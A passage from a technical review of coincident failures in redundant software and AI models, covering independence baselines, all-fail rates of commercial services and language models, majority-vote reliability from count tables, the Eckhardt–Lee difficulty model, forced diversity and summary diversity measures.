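The z-score measures how certain the excess is, but it is a poor measure of its size. In a test of 10,000 inputs with the same failure rates, about 12.6 coincident failures would occur, compared with 1.3 expected by chance. The z-score would fall from 100 to 10, but the observed count would still be about ten times the expected count. The ratio of observed to expected should therefore appear alongside the z-score, preferably for each row. Knight and Leveson's ratio is about 4 for k = 2 and more than 700 for k = 3. They found 361 inputs with k = 4 or more, whereas chance would produce about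 one such input in a thousand experiments of the same size as theirs.

### Commercial services from 2020 to 2022

Toups and colleagues used the same baseline to test whether rival commercial services fail the same people. Their data came from an earlier audit, which recorded answers from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ services between 2020 and 2022. They used eleven datasets, with three services tested on each. The expected all-fail rate in the table is the product of the three services' error rates.

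| Dataset | Task | Error rates of the three services (%) | All fail, expected (%) | All fail, observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB | Facial expressions | 28.3, 34.3, 38.8 | 3.8 | 15.2 |
| AFNET | Facial expressions | 27.7, 31.7, 35.9 | 3.2 | 17.8 |
| EXPW | Facial expressions | 27.2, 34.8, 37.8 | 3.6 | 18.1 |
| FER+ | Facial expressions | 15.6, 31.6, 32.3 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| FLUENT | Spoken commands | 1.9, 2.5, 8.1 | 0.004 | 1.0 |
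| DIGIT | Spoken digits | 21.7, 25.9, 47.2 | 2.7 | 12.9 |
| AMNIST | Spoken digits | 1.5, 1.5, 4.3 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| SHOP | Sentiment | 7.8, 9.5, 12.2 | 0.09 | 3.9 |
| YELP | Sentiment | 4.3, 11.1, 48.6 | 0.23 | 2.1 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 13.6, 21.9, 48.4 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| WAIMAI | Sentiment | 11.0, 15.1, 18.1 | 0.30 | 6.5 |

In the DIGIT row, for example, all three services would fail on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 = 2.7 percent of the recordings, or about 53 of the 2,000, if their failures were independent. All three actually failed on 12.9 percent, or about 258. The ceiling was 21.7 percent, the error rate of Microsoft's service, the best of the three. In most of the datasets, the observed rate was roughly half of the ceiling.

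All three services also succeeded on more inputs than the baseline predicted in every dataset, and mixed results were mostly less common than predicted. This is partly because the error rates fix the average failure count, so extra inputs with three failures require extra inputs with none or one.

Ratios can mislead when the datasets differ in difficulty. The observed all-fail rate is about 260 times the expected rate on FLUENT and only five times on DIGIT, yet on both datasets it lies a little more than halfway from the baseline to the ceiling. FLUENT has the larger ratio because multiplying three small error rates gives a tiny expected rate. IMDB has the smallest ratio, about 3. Its texts have only two possible labels, and the worst service was barely more accurate than random guessing, so its failures could not coincide much with those of the other services.

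Toups and colleagues also examined services that improved by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, 27 percent of the improving service's earlier mistakes were on inputs that both rivals also failed, but only 10 percent of its corrections were. A mistake shared by both rivals was thus about a third as likely to be corrected as any other. Some of the shared mistakes may have been errors in the answer key, which no service could correct.

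On the WAIMAI dataset, Amazon's sentiment service corrected 78 texts that both rivals had failed, 11.6 percent of its corrections, and began to fail on 78 others that both rivals also failed, so the number of texts that all three services failed stayed the same. These results do not match the paper's claim that none of Amazon's 303 improvements were on texts both rivals had failed. The 303 must be a net figure, since 78 is 11.6 percent of about 670.

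On 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, two dermatologists also failed on the same image more often than they would if their errors were independent, and by a wider margin than two image classifiers did. The classifiers' all-fail rate was 8.2 percentage points above the independence baseline for the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. The dermatologists' gap from the baseline did not differ significantly between skin tones.

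### Newer measurements

The independence baseline is almost useless as a prediction for large pools of language models. Chen tested 67 models on 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of the questions, or 5.2 percent. Even if every model failed on half the questions, the chance of all 67 failing on any one question would be less than one in a billion billion if their failures were independent.

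Chen therefore used a stricter baseline, a Gaussian copula, which accounts for the correlation between each pair of models. Each model has a hidden score for each question and fails if the score is below a threshold. The scores follow bell curves, with correlations chosen to match how often each pair of models actually failed together. This baseline predicted an all-fail rate of 2.3 percent, less than half the observed rate. There was no gap for pairs, but the gap grew steadily with the size of the pool. Chen infers that some questions cause every model to fail at once, in a way that the pairwise figures do not capture.

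That inference is reasonable, but it rests on 17 questions, and errors in the answer key or the automatic grading could produce the same pattern. One model's accuracy was off by 26 percentage points under an earlier version of the grader.

In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a Gaussian copula closely matched the number of simultaneous failures among twelve language models on a set of medical questions. The smaller pool may explain the better fit, since Chen's gap also shrank with fewer models.

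The question format also affects the count. Chen found no all-fail inputs when 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions. Chen then retested 79 of the questions without answer options and found 10 that every model failed. With four options, 52 models guessing at random would almost never all miss the right one, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer without guessing. Some questions may also have become ambiguous without their options, which would inflate the count of 10.

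Two studies of automated decisions appear to disagree about how often every decision-maker rejects the same person. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random ranking would have left out 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because firms with good judgment would also turn down the same unsuitable applicants, and 20 firms drawing at random from 20 models use only about 13 different ones. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks and found that exclusion by every model was rare, although the models resembled one another. Pool size explains part of the contrast with Toups and colleagues,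 because adding a model can remove all-fail inputs but never create them.

### Are the versions alike, or are some inputs just hard?

A large excess over the independence baseline does not show that the versions have anything in common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are hard, and each of three versions fails on 55 percent of the hard inputs and 5 percent of the rest. Each version has an overall error rate of 10 percent, so the baseline predicts one all-fail input. If the versions fail independently within each group, the expected number is

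100 × 0.55³ + 900 × 0.05³ ≈ 17.

The excess comes entirely from the mixture of hard and easy inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had proved in general that failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, and real inputs rarely are.

Toups and colleagues anticipated this objection and kept the simple baseline anyway. They argue that hardness is "observer-relative", since an image that is hard for one kind of classifier may be easy for another, or for a person. They themselves had no trouble labelling a sample of the faces on which all three services had failed. Correcting for hardness would mean choosing which observer's difficulty to use, and they wanted to stay neutral. They also point out that the consequences for the people affected are the same whatever causes the failures.

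The point about consequences is right, and it is a good reason to publish the all-fail rate itself. The claim of neutrality is weaker, because the independence baseline also assumes something about difficulty. It assumes that every input is equally hard for a given version, which is the least likely possibility.

The paper's follow-up tests suggest that difficulty explains part of the excess. Ten people had labelled each face in FER+, and the more they disagreed, the more often all three services failed. But the services failed together more than the baseline predicts even on faces where all ten agreed. On the skin photographs that both dermatologists had judged correctly, the two classifiers matched the independence baseline almost exactly. The excess reappeared on the photographs that both had got wrong.

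Toups and colleagues also tried a baseline with two grades of difficulty, in which every service's error rate rises by the same factor on the hard inputs. To fit the data, about a quarter of the inputs had to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. They call these values extreme, but a table for three services isn't enough to confirm them or rule them out. The total and the average failure count fix two of the table's four counts, which leaves two free numbers to fit with the baseline's two settings.

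DIGIT shows the limits of such a baseline. Google's service failed on 47.2 percent of the recordings. In the most extreme case, all three services' failures fall within one hard group of that size, where the services fail on 46, 55 and 100 percent of the recordings. If failures within the group were independent, all three services would fail together on 0.472 × 0.46 × 0.55 = 11.9 percent of all recordings, slightly below the observed 12.9 percent but within sampling error. Difficulty of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain the whole excess. However, if the factor can differ between services, a difficulty baseline can predict any rate up to the ceiling of 21.7 percent.

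Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much the choice of baseline matters. They reanalysed two large collections of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, using a baseline from item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question from the data, and assumes that models otherwise fail independently. Most pairs of models showed strong excess correlation when the baseline left out difficulty. Including difficulty shrank the excess sharply and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

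A flexible enough baseline can account for any dependence between failures. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of failures, there is some set of hidden input types within which the versions fail independently. A trivial way to construct such a set is to treat each row pattern as its own type. For example, if A, B and C all fail on some inputs, those inputs form one type, and no dependence remains within that type.

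Estimating difficulty from the pool under test causes a similar problem, because it can make near-duplicate classifiers appear independent. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation between them almost vanished, because the questions those models failed together counted as difficult. It returned when they added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right. The same happened with 40 classifiers of one type, called random forests, trained to predict people's incomes.

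A difficulty baseline is more convincing if the measure of difficulty comes from outside the pool, such as the noise level of a recording, the amount of disagreement among human labellers or the error rate of unrelated models. The tester sorts the inputs into groups by this measure and shuffles each column only within each group. In the example with 100 hard inputs, these shuffles would average 17 all-fail inputs instead of one, so an observed count of 40 would give reason to suspect a further link, but 17 would not. Nogueira and colleagues made a simple split of this kind by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately.

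Comparing the counts with those expected under independence shows how far off someone would be if they multiplied the error rates, which matters to anyone relying on a vote or a second opinion. Comparing them within difficulty groups tests whether the versions share more failures than difficulty explains, perhaps because they learned from the same data. The second comparison is better for deciding whether to replace one of the versions with a model from another source.

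Jo and colleagues advise choosing the baselines on theoretical grounds before seeing the results, reporting all of them, and investigating any disagreement. They did this with one of their collections, answers from 451 mostly open models. Giving each model two kinds of ability instead of one removed more of the correlation, and the models then fell into two clusters. The clusters matched the models' makers and families more closely than any subject, so the researchers left the second ability out of the baseline, though there would have been a case for including it if the clusters had reflected a talent for mathematics or reading. They concluded that some of the models do share failures because of their common origins.

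## From counts to the reliability of a combined system

A count table shows exactly how often majority votes would have failed on the test inputs, averaged over every possible voting group of versions. The calculation doesn't require the versions to fail independently.

### The average vote

Suppose that m of the N versions in a pool vote, where m is odd, and that k of the N fail on some input. Of all the possible groups of m, C(k, i) · C(N − k, m − i) contain exactly i failing versions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The vote goes wrong if i is at least (m + 1)/2. Counting the groups where this happens, dividing by the number of groups and averaging over the T inputs gives the average failure rate:

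V_m = Σ_k (n_k / T) · Σ_{i ≥ (m+1)/2} C(k, i) · C(N − k, m − i) / C(N, m).

The inner sum is the hypergeometric probability that m versions drawn without replacement include a majority of failing ones. A vote without a correct majority counts as a failure here too.

The five versions in the first pool form ten triples, and a triple's majority vote is wrong when at least two of its versions fail. On input 8, where two versions fail, three triples contain both. On input 6, where three fail, seven triples contain at least two of them, and on input 3 all ten triples fail. Over the ten inputs, 20 of the 100 votes are wrong. This 20 percent error rate equals both the average for a single version and the rate for all five voting together. In the spread-out pool, no triple fails on any input.

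Knight and Leveson's 27 programs form 2,925 triples. If two programs fail on an input, 25 of those triples contain both, one for each possible third member. The table gives the corresponding number for every failure count.

| Programs that failed (k) | Inputs (n_k) | Triples that fail, of 2,925 | Contribution to V_3, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 25 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 343 | 73 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 242 | 142 | 11.7 |
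| 5 | 73 | 230 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 32 | 335 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 12 | 455 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 588 | 0.4 |

The total is 36.7 failures per million inputs. An average program alone fails 702 times per million, so voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of 19. Voting among independent programs with the same error rates would have produced about 1.1 failures per million. The 15,206 inputs on which only one program failed add nothing to the total, while the 361 inputs on which four or more failed account for almost two thirds of it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, reported nearly the same average for all the triples, 36.67 per million.

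Larger groups continue to improve, but far more slowly than independence predicts.

| Programs voting (m) | Average failures per million | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 3 | 36.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 0.0016 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 0.000002 |

A majority vote among 17 or more programs would not have failed on any of the million tests, because at least nine programs would have had to fail on the same input, and no more than eight ever did.

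These are averages, and individual triples differ widely. Six of the programs never failed, so the 335 triples that include at least two of them never fail either. Programs 3 and 20, which came from different universities, failed together on 325 of the million inputs, so any triple containing both fails at least that often. On their own, 19 of the 27 programs failed less often than that. The count table can't distinguish these triples because it doesn't record which versions failed. Someone who has already chosen three versions can count that triple's wrong votes directly from the failure matrix.

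A program that fails often can do less harm to a vote than one that fails less often. Littlewood and his co-authors removed the worst programs one at a time and recalculated the averages. Removing program 22, which had just over half of all the failures, halved the failure rate of an average single program but lowered that of an average triple only from 36.7 to 31.7 per million. Removing program 20, which came fifth in the order and had 936 failures, cut the triples' rate from 25.8 to 11.6 per million. Program 22 mostly failed alone, so the others outvoted it, whereas many of program 20's failures coincided with those of other programs.

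They were testing the software researcher Les Hatton's 1997 argument that three ordinary versions are a better investment than one excellent version, and that the advantage grows as versions improve. In Knight and Leveson's data, the ratio between the two failure rates first fell from 19 to 7 as the four worst programs were removed, then rose unevenly to 92 after fifteen removals. In a second experiment, the advantage shrank as versions became more reliable. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, tested twenty versions of an aerospace program, with some sensors deliberately disabled in part of the tests. The ratio was 64 when single versions failed 6,387 times per million, but only about 2 when they failed 38 times per million. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance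 whether the ratio will rise or fall as versions improve, which seems right on this evidence.

### The ceiling set by all-fail inputs

A majority vote is only one way to combine versions. A system could instead follow the version that reports the highest confidence, send each type of input to the version that handles it best, or ask another model to choose between the answers. All these rules pass on an answer that one of the versions gave. On an all-fail input every available answer is wrong, so the accuracy of any such rule is at most

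1 − n_N / T.

In the first five-version pool, the ceiling is 90 percent and the majority vote reaches 80 percent. For Kohli's nine judges, the ceiling is 94.9 percent, but voting achieved only 72.0 percent. Most of that vote's mistakes were on items that at least one judge got right. The ceiling for Chen's 67 language models, which later sections examine, is 94.8 percent.

A combined system may still not reach a high ceiling, because doing so requires a rule that picks a correct answer whenever any version gives one. A high ceiling can even be meaningless. If every question is yes-or-no, a version that always answers yes and a version that always answers no are never both wrong, so their ceiling is 100 percent even though neither uses the input.

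The ceiling for smaller groups also follows from the count table. The chance that m randomly chosen versions all fail on an input with failure count k is C(k, m) / C(N, m), and averaging this over the inputs gives the all-fail rate of an average group. For Knight and Leveson's programs it is 13.0 per million for pairs and 1.1 per million for triples. A perfect selector working with an average triple would thus fail 1.1 times per million, compared with 36.7 for the vote. (That independent programs would have achieved 1.1 by voting is a coincidence.)

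Some safety systems achieve this lower rate without selecting anything. The main example in Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review is a nuclear plant in which two programs monitor for danger and either can shut the reactor down. The system misses an emergency only if both programs miss it, which for an average pair of Knight and Leveson's programs would mean 13 misses per million. This design works because even an unnecessary shutdown is safe, but it also lets either program cause a false alarm.

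A rule that builds a new answer from parts of the programs' answers can be correct even when every program fails. Each of Knight and Leveson's programs produces 241 results per input. Suppose three of them each get one result wrong, and each error is in a different result. All three programs fail on that input, but a majority vote on each result gets all 241 right, because at least two of the three programs are correct on every result.

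Averaging classifiers' scores can give the right answer even when every classifier is wrong. Suppose three classifiers score a photograph of a dog. Each gives 45 percent to dog, but the first gives 50 percent to cat, the second 50 percent to fox and the third 50 percent to wolf. All three fail, but dog has the highest average score, 45 percent, because no other animal can average more than 20 percent. A language model that reads several draft answers and writes its own may also correct a mistake that they all share. However, a rule that can give an answer none of the versions gave may also fail on inputs that every version got right, which cannot happen with a rule that only selects one of their answers.

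### Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficulty

The formula for V_m describes only the versions in the pool. Drawing conclusions about versions not yet written requires a model of how versions are produced. Eckhardt and Lee proposed one in 1985, and most later theory builds on it.

They imagined a population of all the programmers who might write a program to a given specification. The *difficulty* of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of the resulting programs that fail on it. (Their own term was the "intensity of coincident errors".) The model makes two assumptions: the versions are a random sample from this population, and the inputs are independent draws from a fixed usage distribution, Q. Since the versions are drawn separately, the number of failures among m of them on a given input follows a binomial distribution. A vote on an input of difficulty y therefore fails with probability

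h(y; m) = Σ_{i ≥ (m+1)/2} C(m, i) · y^i · (1 − y)^{m − i}.

For three versions this is 3y² − 2y³. Now let G(y) be the probability that an input drawn from the usage distribution has difficulty y or less. Averaging over inputs gives the expected failure rate of an m-version vote:

P_m = ∫ h(y; m) dG(y).

The average performance of a vote thus depends on the task and its programmers only through the distribution G. Two tasks with the same G have the same P_m for every m, even if their inputs are very different.

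In an example from the review by Littlewood and colleagues, a system receives only five different inputs, and teams can write only four different programs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Each input's difficulty is the sum of the probabilities of the programs that fail on it. The second and third programs fail on input 3, so its difficulty is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

| Input | Share of use | Difficulty (θ) |
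|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

The average difficulty, weighted by how often each input is used, is 0.58 percent, which is how often a random program fails. Two programs drawn separately both fail on input 3 with probability 0.6², and averaging such squares over all five inputs with the same weights gives a joint failure rate of 0.37 percent. Multiplying the two programs' error rates would give 0.58% × 0.58% = 0.0034 percent, about 110 times too low.

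The proof that independence requires constant difficulty generalises this calculation. Two randomly drawn versions both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so they both fail on a random input with probability E[θ²], the average of θ² over the usage distribution. If they failed independently, the probability would be the product of their failure rates, (E[θ])². The difference between the two is

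E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = Var(θ),

the variance of difficulty. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input has the same difficulty, apart from inputs that never occur. In the other direction, if difficulty is a constant c, then any number n of versions all fail together with probability cⁿ, which is exactly what independence means.

Reliable versions do not necessarily fail independently. Whether they do depends on how unevenly their failures are spread across the inputs. Eckhardt and Lee compare this with tossing two similar coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

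The programmers in this model never influence each other, and for any particular input their programs fail independently. Their failures are dependent only when the input is unknown. If the first version fails, the input is probably difficult, so the second version's probability of failure rises from p = E[θ] to p + Var(θ)/p.

The same effect can occur in hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes a similar model that Hughes published in 1987, apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's. In one illustration, an emergency cooling system has two identical pumps. If one fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, each set of conditions stops either every pump or none, so a second pump does not make the system more reliable.

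The theorem is about averages over the whole population, so it allows for pairs of versions that never fail together. Eckhardt and Lee point out that such a pair can come from a population in which difficulty is constant, just as a fair coin can land heads twice. Finding one good pair does not show that the next will be good.

### How many versions to use

If programs fail independently, adding voters always helps as long as each program is right more than half the time. When some inputs are harder than others, a low average failure rate no longer guarantees this. In the five-input example, a single program fails 0.58 percent of the time, but a vote among three fails 0.63 percent. Most programs fail on inputs 3 and 4, so a vote makes failure on those inputs more likely.

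Voting lowers the failure rate on inputs with a difficulty below one half and raises it on inputs with a difficulty above one half. The gain at any distance below one half equals the loss at the same distance above. As Eckhardt and Lee found, voting therefore cannot hurt on average if inputs at each distance below one half are at least as common as those at the same distance above. The simplest case is a task where no input has a difficulty above one half. Triples gained nothing in the first five-version pool because two fifths of the versions failed on input 8 and three fifths on input 6, so the gain on input 8 cancelled the loss on input 6.

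They had no measurements of difficulty, so they calculated P_m for several invented distributions. In the first, 98.98 percent of inputs had a difficulty of zero and the rest ranged from 0.01 to 0.10, with the harder ones rarer. A single version failed on about two in 10,000 inputs. Five voting versions failed about a hundredth as often, but would have failed less than a hundred-thousandth as often if their failures had been independent. To get below one failure in a billion, the system needed 17 versions instead of the five that would have been enough under independence.

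Small changes in the number and difficulty of the hardest inputs had large effects on how many versions were needed. If one input in 100,000 had a difficulty of 0.05 and the rest had a difficulty of zero, nine versions were enough to get below one failure in a billion. If seven inputs in 100,000 had difficulties between 0.05 and 0.15, the system needed 21 versions, even though a single version still failed only about five or six times in a million.

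For some distributions of difficulty, adding voters cannot reduce the failure rate below a certain limit. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on every input with a difficulty below one half and almost certain to be wrong on every input above it. The failure rate therefore approaches the probability of meeting an input with a difficulty above one half, plus half the probability of meeting one at exactly one half. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's cases, no number of versions could bring the failure rate below five in a million.

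In another case the failure rate was lowest with seven versions and rose slightly as more were added. A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a task has two equally common groups of difficult inputs, with difficulty 0.1 in one and 0.6 in the other. The table gives the number of wrong votes for 1,000 inputs from each group.

| Versions voting | Difficulty 0.1 | Difficulty 0.6 | Total |
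|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| 3 | 28 | 648 | 676 |
| 5 | 9 | 683 | 691 |
| 7 | 3 | 710 | 713 |

Three versions are best here, and seven are worse than one. Going from one version to three removes most of the failures in the easier group, so adding more versions prevents few further failures there while still causing more in the harder group.

Eckhardt and Lee thought the worst of their cases unlikely for critical software. Knight and Leveson's results support this view, since no input caused more than 30 percent of the programs to fail. Difficulties above one half are much more plausible for language models. All nine of Kohli's judges failed together on about one item in twenty, and adding more judges of the same kind would probably not help on those items.

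### Estimating difficulty from the count table

The model looks hard to apply, because nobody can sample a large population of programmers for every input. But an average vote depends only on the *moments* of difficulty, E[θ], E[θ²], E[θ³] and so on, and the count table gives estimates of these:

E[θ^j] ≈ Σ_k n_k · C(k, j) / (T · C(N, j)), for j from 1 to N.

To see why, take a single input and consider every group of j versions from the pool. There are C(N, j) such groups, and in each one all j versions fail with probability θ^j, so the expected number of groups that fail completely is C(N, j) · θ^j. If k versions fail, the actual number of such groups is C(k, j), so C(k, j) / C(N, j) equals θ^j on average. Averaging over inputs drawn from the usage distribution gives the formula.

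Estimating the difficulty of each input as k/N and averaging the squares or cubes gives answers that are too high, because an input can have a high failure count by luck and squaring exaggerates the effect. For Knight and Leveson's data, the average of (k/27)² is 38.5 per million, about three times the correct estimate of E[θ²]. More than half of the 38.5 comes from inputs on which only one program failed, even though no two programs failed together on those inputs.

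The formula gives these values for their programs:

| Moment | Calculation | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| E[θ] | 18,962 / 27 | 702.3 |
| E[θ²] | 4,550 / 351 | 12.96 |
| E[θ³] | 3,213 / 2,925 | 1.10 |
| E[θ⁴] | 1,647 / 17,550 | 0.09 |

The second and third are the all-fail rates of an average pair and an average triple, as calculated earlier. Putting them into the expression for a three-version vote gives 3 × 12.96 − 2 × 1.10 = 36.7 failures per million, the same as counting the triples directly. The two calculations always agree. The result is exact for these 27 programs and these million inputs, but it is much less certain as an estimate for new programs, because a few programs such as number 20 can change it by a factor of two.

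The moments also show that difficulty varied widely between inputs. Its variance was about 12.5 per million, so its standard deviation was about 0.0035, five times the average difficulty of 0.0007. If one randomly chosen program failed on an input, the chance that a second would also fail was 12.96 / 702.3, or 1.8 percent, compared with 0.07 percent on a random input.

Because h(y; m) is a polynomial of degree m, the first m moments of the difficulty distribution are enough to calculate P_m. A pool of N versions therefore gives estimates for votes of up to N versions. It does not determine how a larger group would perform, because quite different distributions can share the same first N moments.

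Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that programs and inputs play symmetrical roles in the model, so the same approach works with the rows and columns of the failure matrix exchanged. A program that fails on one random input is probably a weak one, so it is more likely to fail on the next. In Knight and Leveson's data, the probability of that second failure was 0.55 percent, about eight times the average failure probability.

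### Versions made by different methods

Littlewood and Miller's main contribution was to drop the assumption that all the versions come from one population. A manager can require one team to use a different programming language or a different way of testing from another. Engineers call this *forced diversity*. Each method, A or B, then has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and the probability that a version made by each fails on a random input is

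E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The first term is what independence predicts. The second, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Eckhardt and Lee's result is the special case in which the two functions are identical, so the covariance becomes a variance and cannot be negative. With different methods it can be negative, and the versions then fail together less often than independent ones would.

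For example, suppose a system receives two equally common kinds of input. Programs made by method A fail on 2 percent of the first kind and none of the second, and programs made by method B do the opposite. Every program has an average failure rate of 1 percent. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01 percent of inputs. Two A programs both fail on 0.02 percent, while an A program and a B program never fail together.

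A mixed pair also has a guarantee of a sort. Since the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative,

E[θ_A · θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2.

A mixed pair is therefore at least as reliable, on average, as the mean of an A pair and a B pair. If the two kinds of pair are equally reliable, a mixed pair is on average at least as reliable as either. *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (Salako, 2012) states a result of this kind for a manager who is indifferent between the methods. Without that indifference, the guarantee is weaker. If method B produces much less reliable programs, two A programs may be more reliable than a mixed pair, even though the two methods' programs fail on different inputs.

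There is little evidence for a negative covariance. In their review, Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two experiments. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in the other experiment, in which the researchers had planted errors in the programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case "rather a contrived one".

Treating Knight and Leveson's two universities as two methods gives a similar answer. Knight and Leveson published the number of shared failures for each of the 162 pairs with one program from Virginia and one from Irvine. These pairs averaged 10.9 shared failures per million inputs, compared with 0.36 if the programs had failed independently, so the covariance was strongly positive. The other 189 pairs, with both programs from the same university, averaged 14.7. Mixing the universities may have helped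 a little, but a difference of this size could easily be luck. Two pairs that included program 20 supplied over a third of the shared failures between universities.

For systems that fail only if every version fails, Littlewood and Miller also showed how to divide the versions among the methods. With five versions and three equally good methods, AABBC (two versions from A, two from B and one from C) is better than AAABC. No such simple rule holds for a majority vote among three versions. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of difficult input, and versions made by method A always fail on the first and second, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. A vote among three A versions fails on two kinds of input. A vote with one version from each method fails on all three, because each kind defeats two of the voters. Spreading failures across more inputs helps when one correct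 version is enough, but it can hurt when the system needs a correct majority.

Both models assume that the teams work in complete isolation. In *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures*, Salako and Strigini (2013) doubt that this happens in practice, since teams read the same textbooks and receive the same corrections to the specification. They also question whether isolation is always best. Correcting a mistake in the specification removes a fault that several versions would otherwise share, but it may also lead every team to see the problem the same way. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 partly because isolating the programmers would have kept them from talking to the systems engineers, and those conversations help catch mistakes in the requirements.

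Testing involves a similar trade-off. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) extends the model to versions that improve as testers find and repair their faults. If testers notice every failure and repair it perfectly, no input becomes more difficult, but the variation in difficulty can grow or shrink. In principle, testing could even out the difficulties until the remaining failures were independent, though the paper leaves open whether that is realistic. Some kinds of testing, such as running the versions side by side and investigating where they disagree, may make each version more reliable but also make their remaining failures more alike.

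## Summary numbers, and choosing which versions to combine

A count table for 27 programs has 28 rows, so comparing pools is awkward. Researchers often reduce the table to a single number, usually called a measure of diversity, and use it to decide which versions to combine. The common measures are easy to calculate, but none reliably predicts how much a vote will help.

### Four summary numbers

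The simplest summary number is the variance, across inputs, of k/N, the share of versions that fail on an input. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, illustrate it with three teams of seven classifiers, where every classifier is right on 60 of 100 inputs. If all seven fail on the same 40 inputs, the variance is 0.240. If they fail independently, it is about 0.034, and if their failures are spread almost evenly over the inputs, it is 0.004.

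In Knight and Leveson's data, the fraction of programs that fail on each input has a variance of 38.0 per million. This is three times the variance of difficulty, 12.5 per million, because chance also affects how many programs fail. Independent programs with the same error rates would have had a variance of about 26 per million.

Partridge and Krzanowski proposed two other measures. Their *generalised diversity* compares p(1), the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a random input, with p(2), the chance that two randomly chosen versions both fail:

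GD = 1 − p(2) / p(1), where p(2) = Σ_k (n_k / T) · k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The ratio p(2)/p(1) is the chance that a second version fails when the first has failed. Generalised diversity is therefore the chance that the second version gets that input right. It is 0 if the versions always fail together and 1 if no two ever fail together. For Knight and Leveson's programs it is 1 − 12.96/702.3 = 0.982.

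*Coincident failure diversity* leaves out the inputs that every version gets right. Each remaining input scores 1 if one version fails and 0 if all fail, with equal steps in between, and the measure is the average score:

CFD = Σ_{k ≥ 1} n_k · (N − k) / (N − 1), divided by (T − n_0).

On 16,461 inputs, at least one of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed, and an average of 1.152 programs failed on each of these inputs. The result is (27 − 1.152)/26 = 0.994.

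The *effective number of votes* comes from survey statistics. If N versions have the same error rate e and fail independently, the variance of k/N is e(1 − e)/N. If the average correlation between the errors of two versions is ρ, the variance grows to e(1 − e) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. A smaller group of n independent versions would have a variance of e(1 − e)/n. Setting the last two equal gives

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

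Calculating ρ exactly requires the failure matrix, because it uses the correlation between each pair of versions. The count table is enough to calculate a substitute, (p(2) − p(1)²) / (p(1) · (1 − p(1))), which equals ρ when all versions have the same error rate. The substitute is necessary for Knight and Leveson's data because six of their programs never failed, and the correlation with a program that never fails is undefined. Its value for their data is 0.018, which corresponds to 18.5 effective votes out of 27.

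| | First five-version pool | Spread-out pool | Knight and Leveson | The same 27 programs if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of k/N | 0.112 | 0 | 0.000038 | 0.000026 |
| Generalised diversity | 0.30 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.9995 |
| Coincident failure diversity | 0.42 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.9997 |
| Effective votes | 1.4 | no finite value | 18.5 | 27 |

Votes among three of these programs failed about 33 times as often as votes among independent programs would have, despite near-perfect values of 0.982 and 0.994. When failures are rare, independent programs score almost exactly 1, so small shortfalls matter. Generalised diversity is 0.018 below 1 in the real data and 0.0005 below 1 under independence, a ratio of about 36. Anyone who publishes one of these numbers should also report its value under independence.

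The effective number of votes also stops being meaningful when versions avoid each other's failures. In the spread-out pool, ρ is −0.25, so the denominator is zero and the effective number is undefined.

### How well the measures predict the gain from voting

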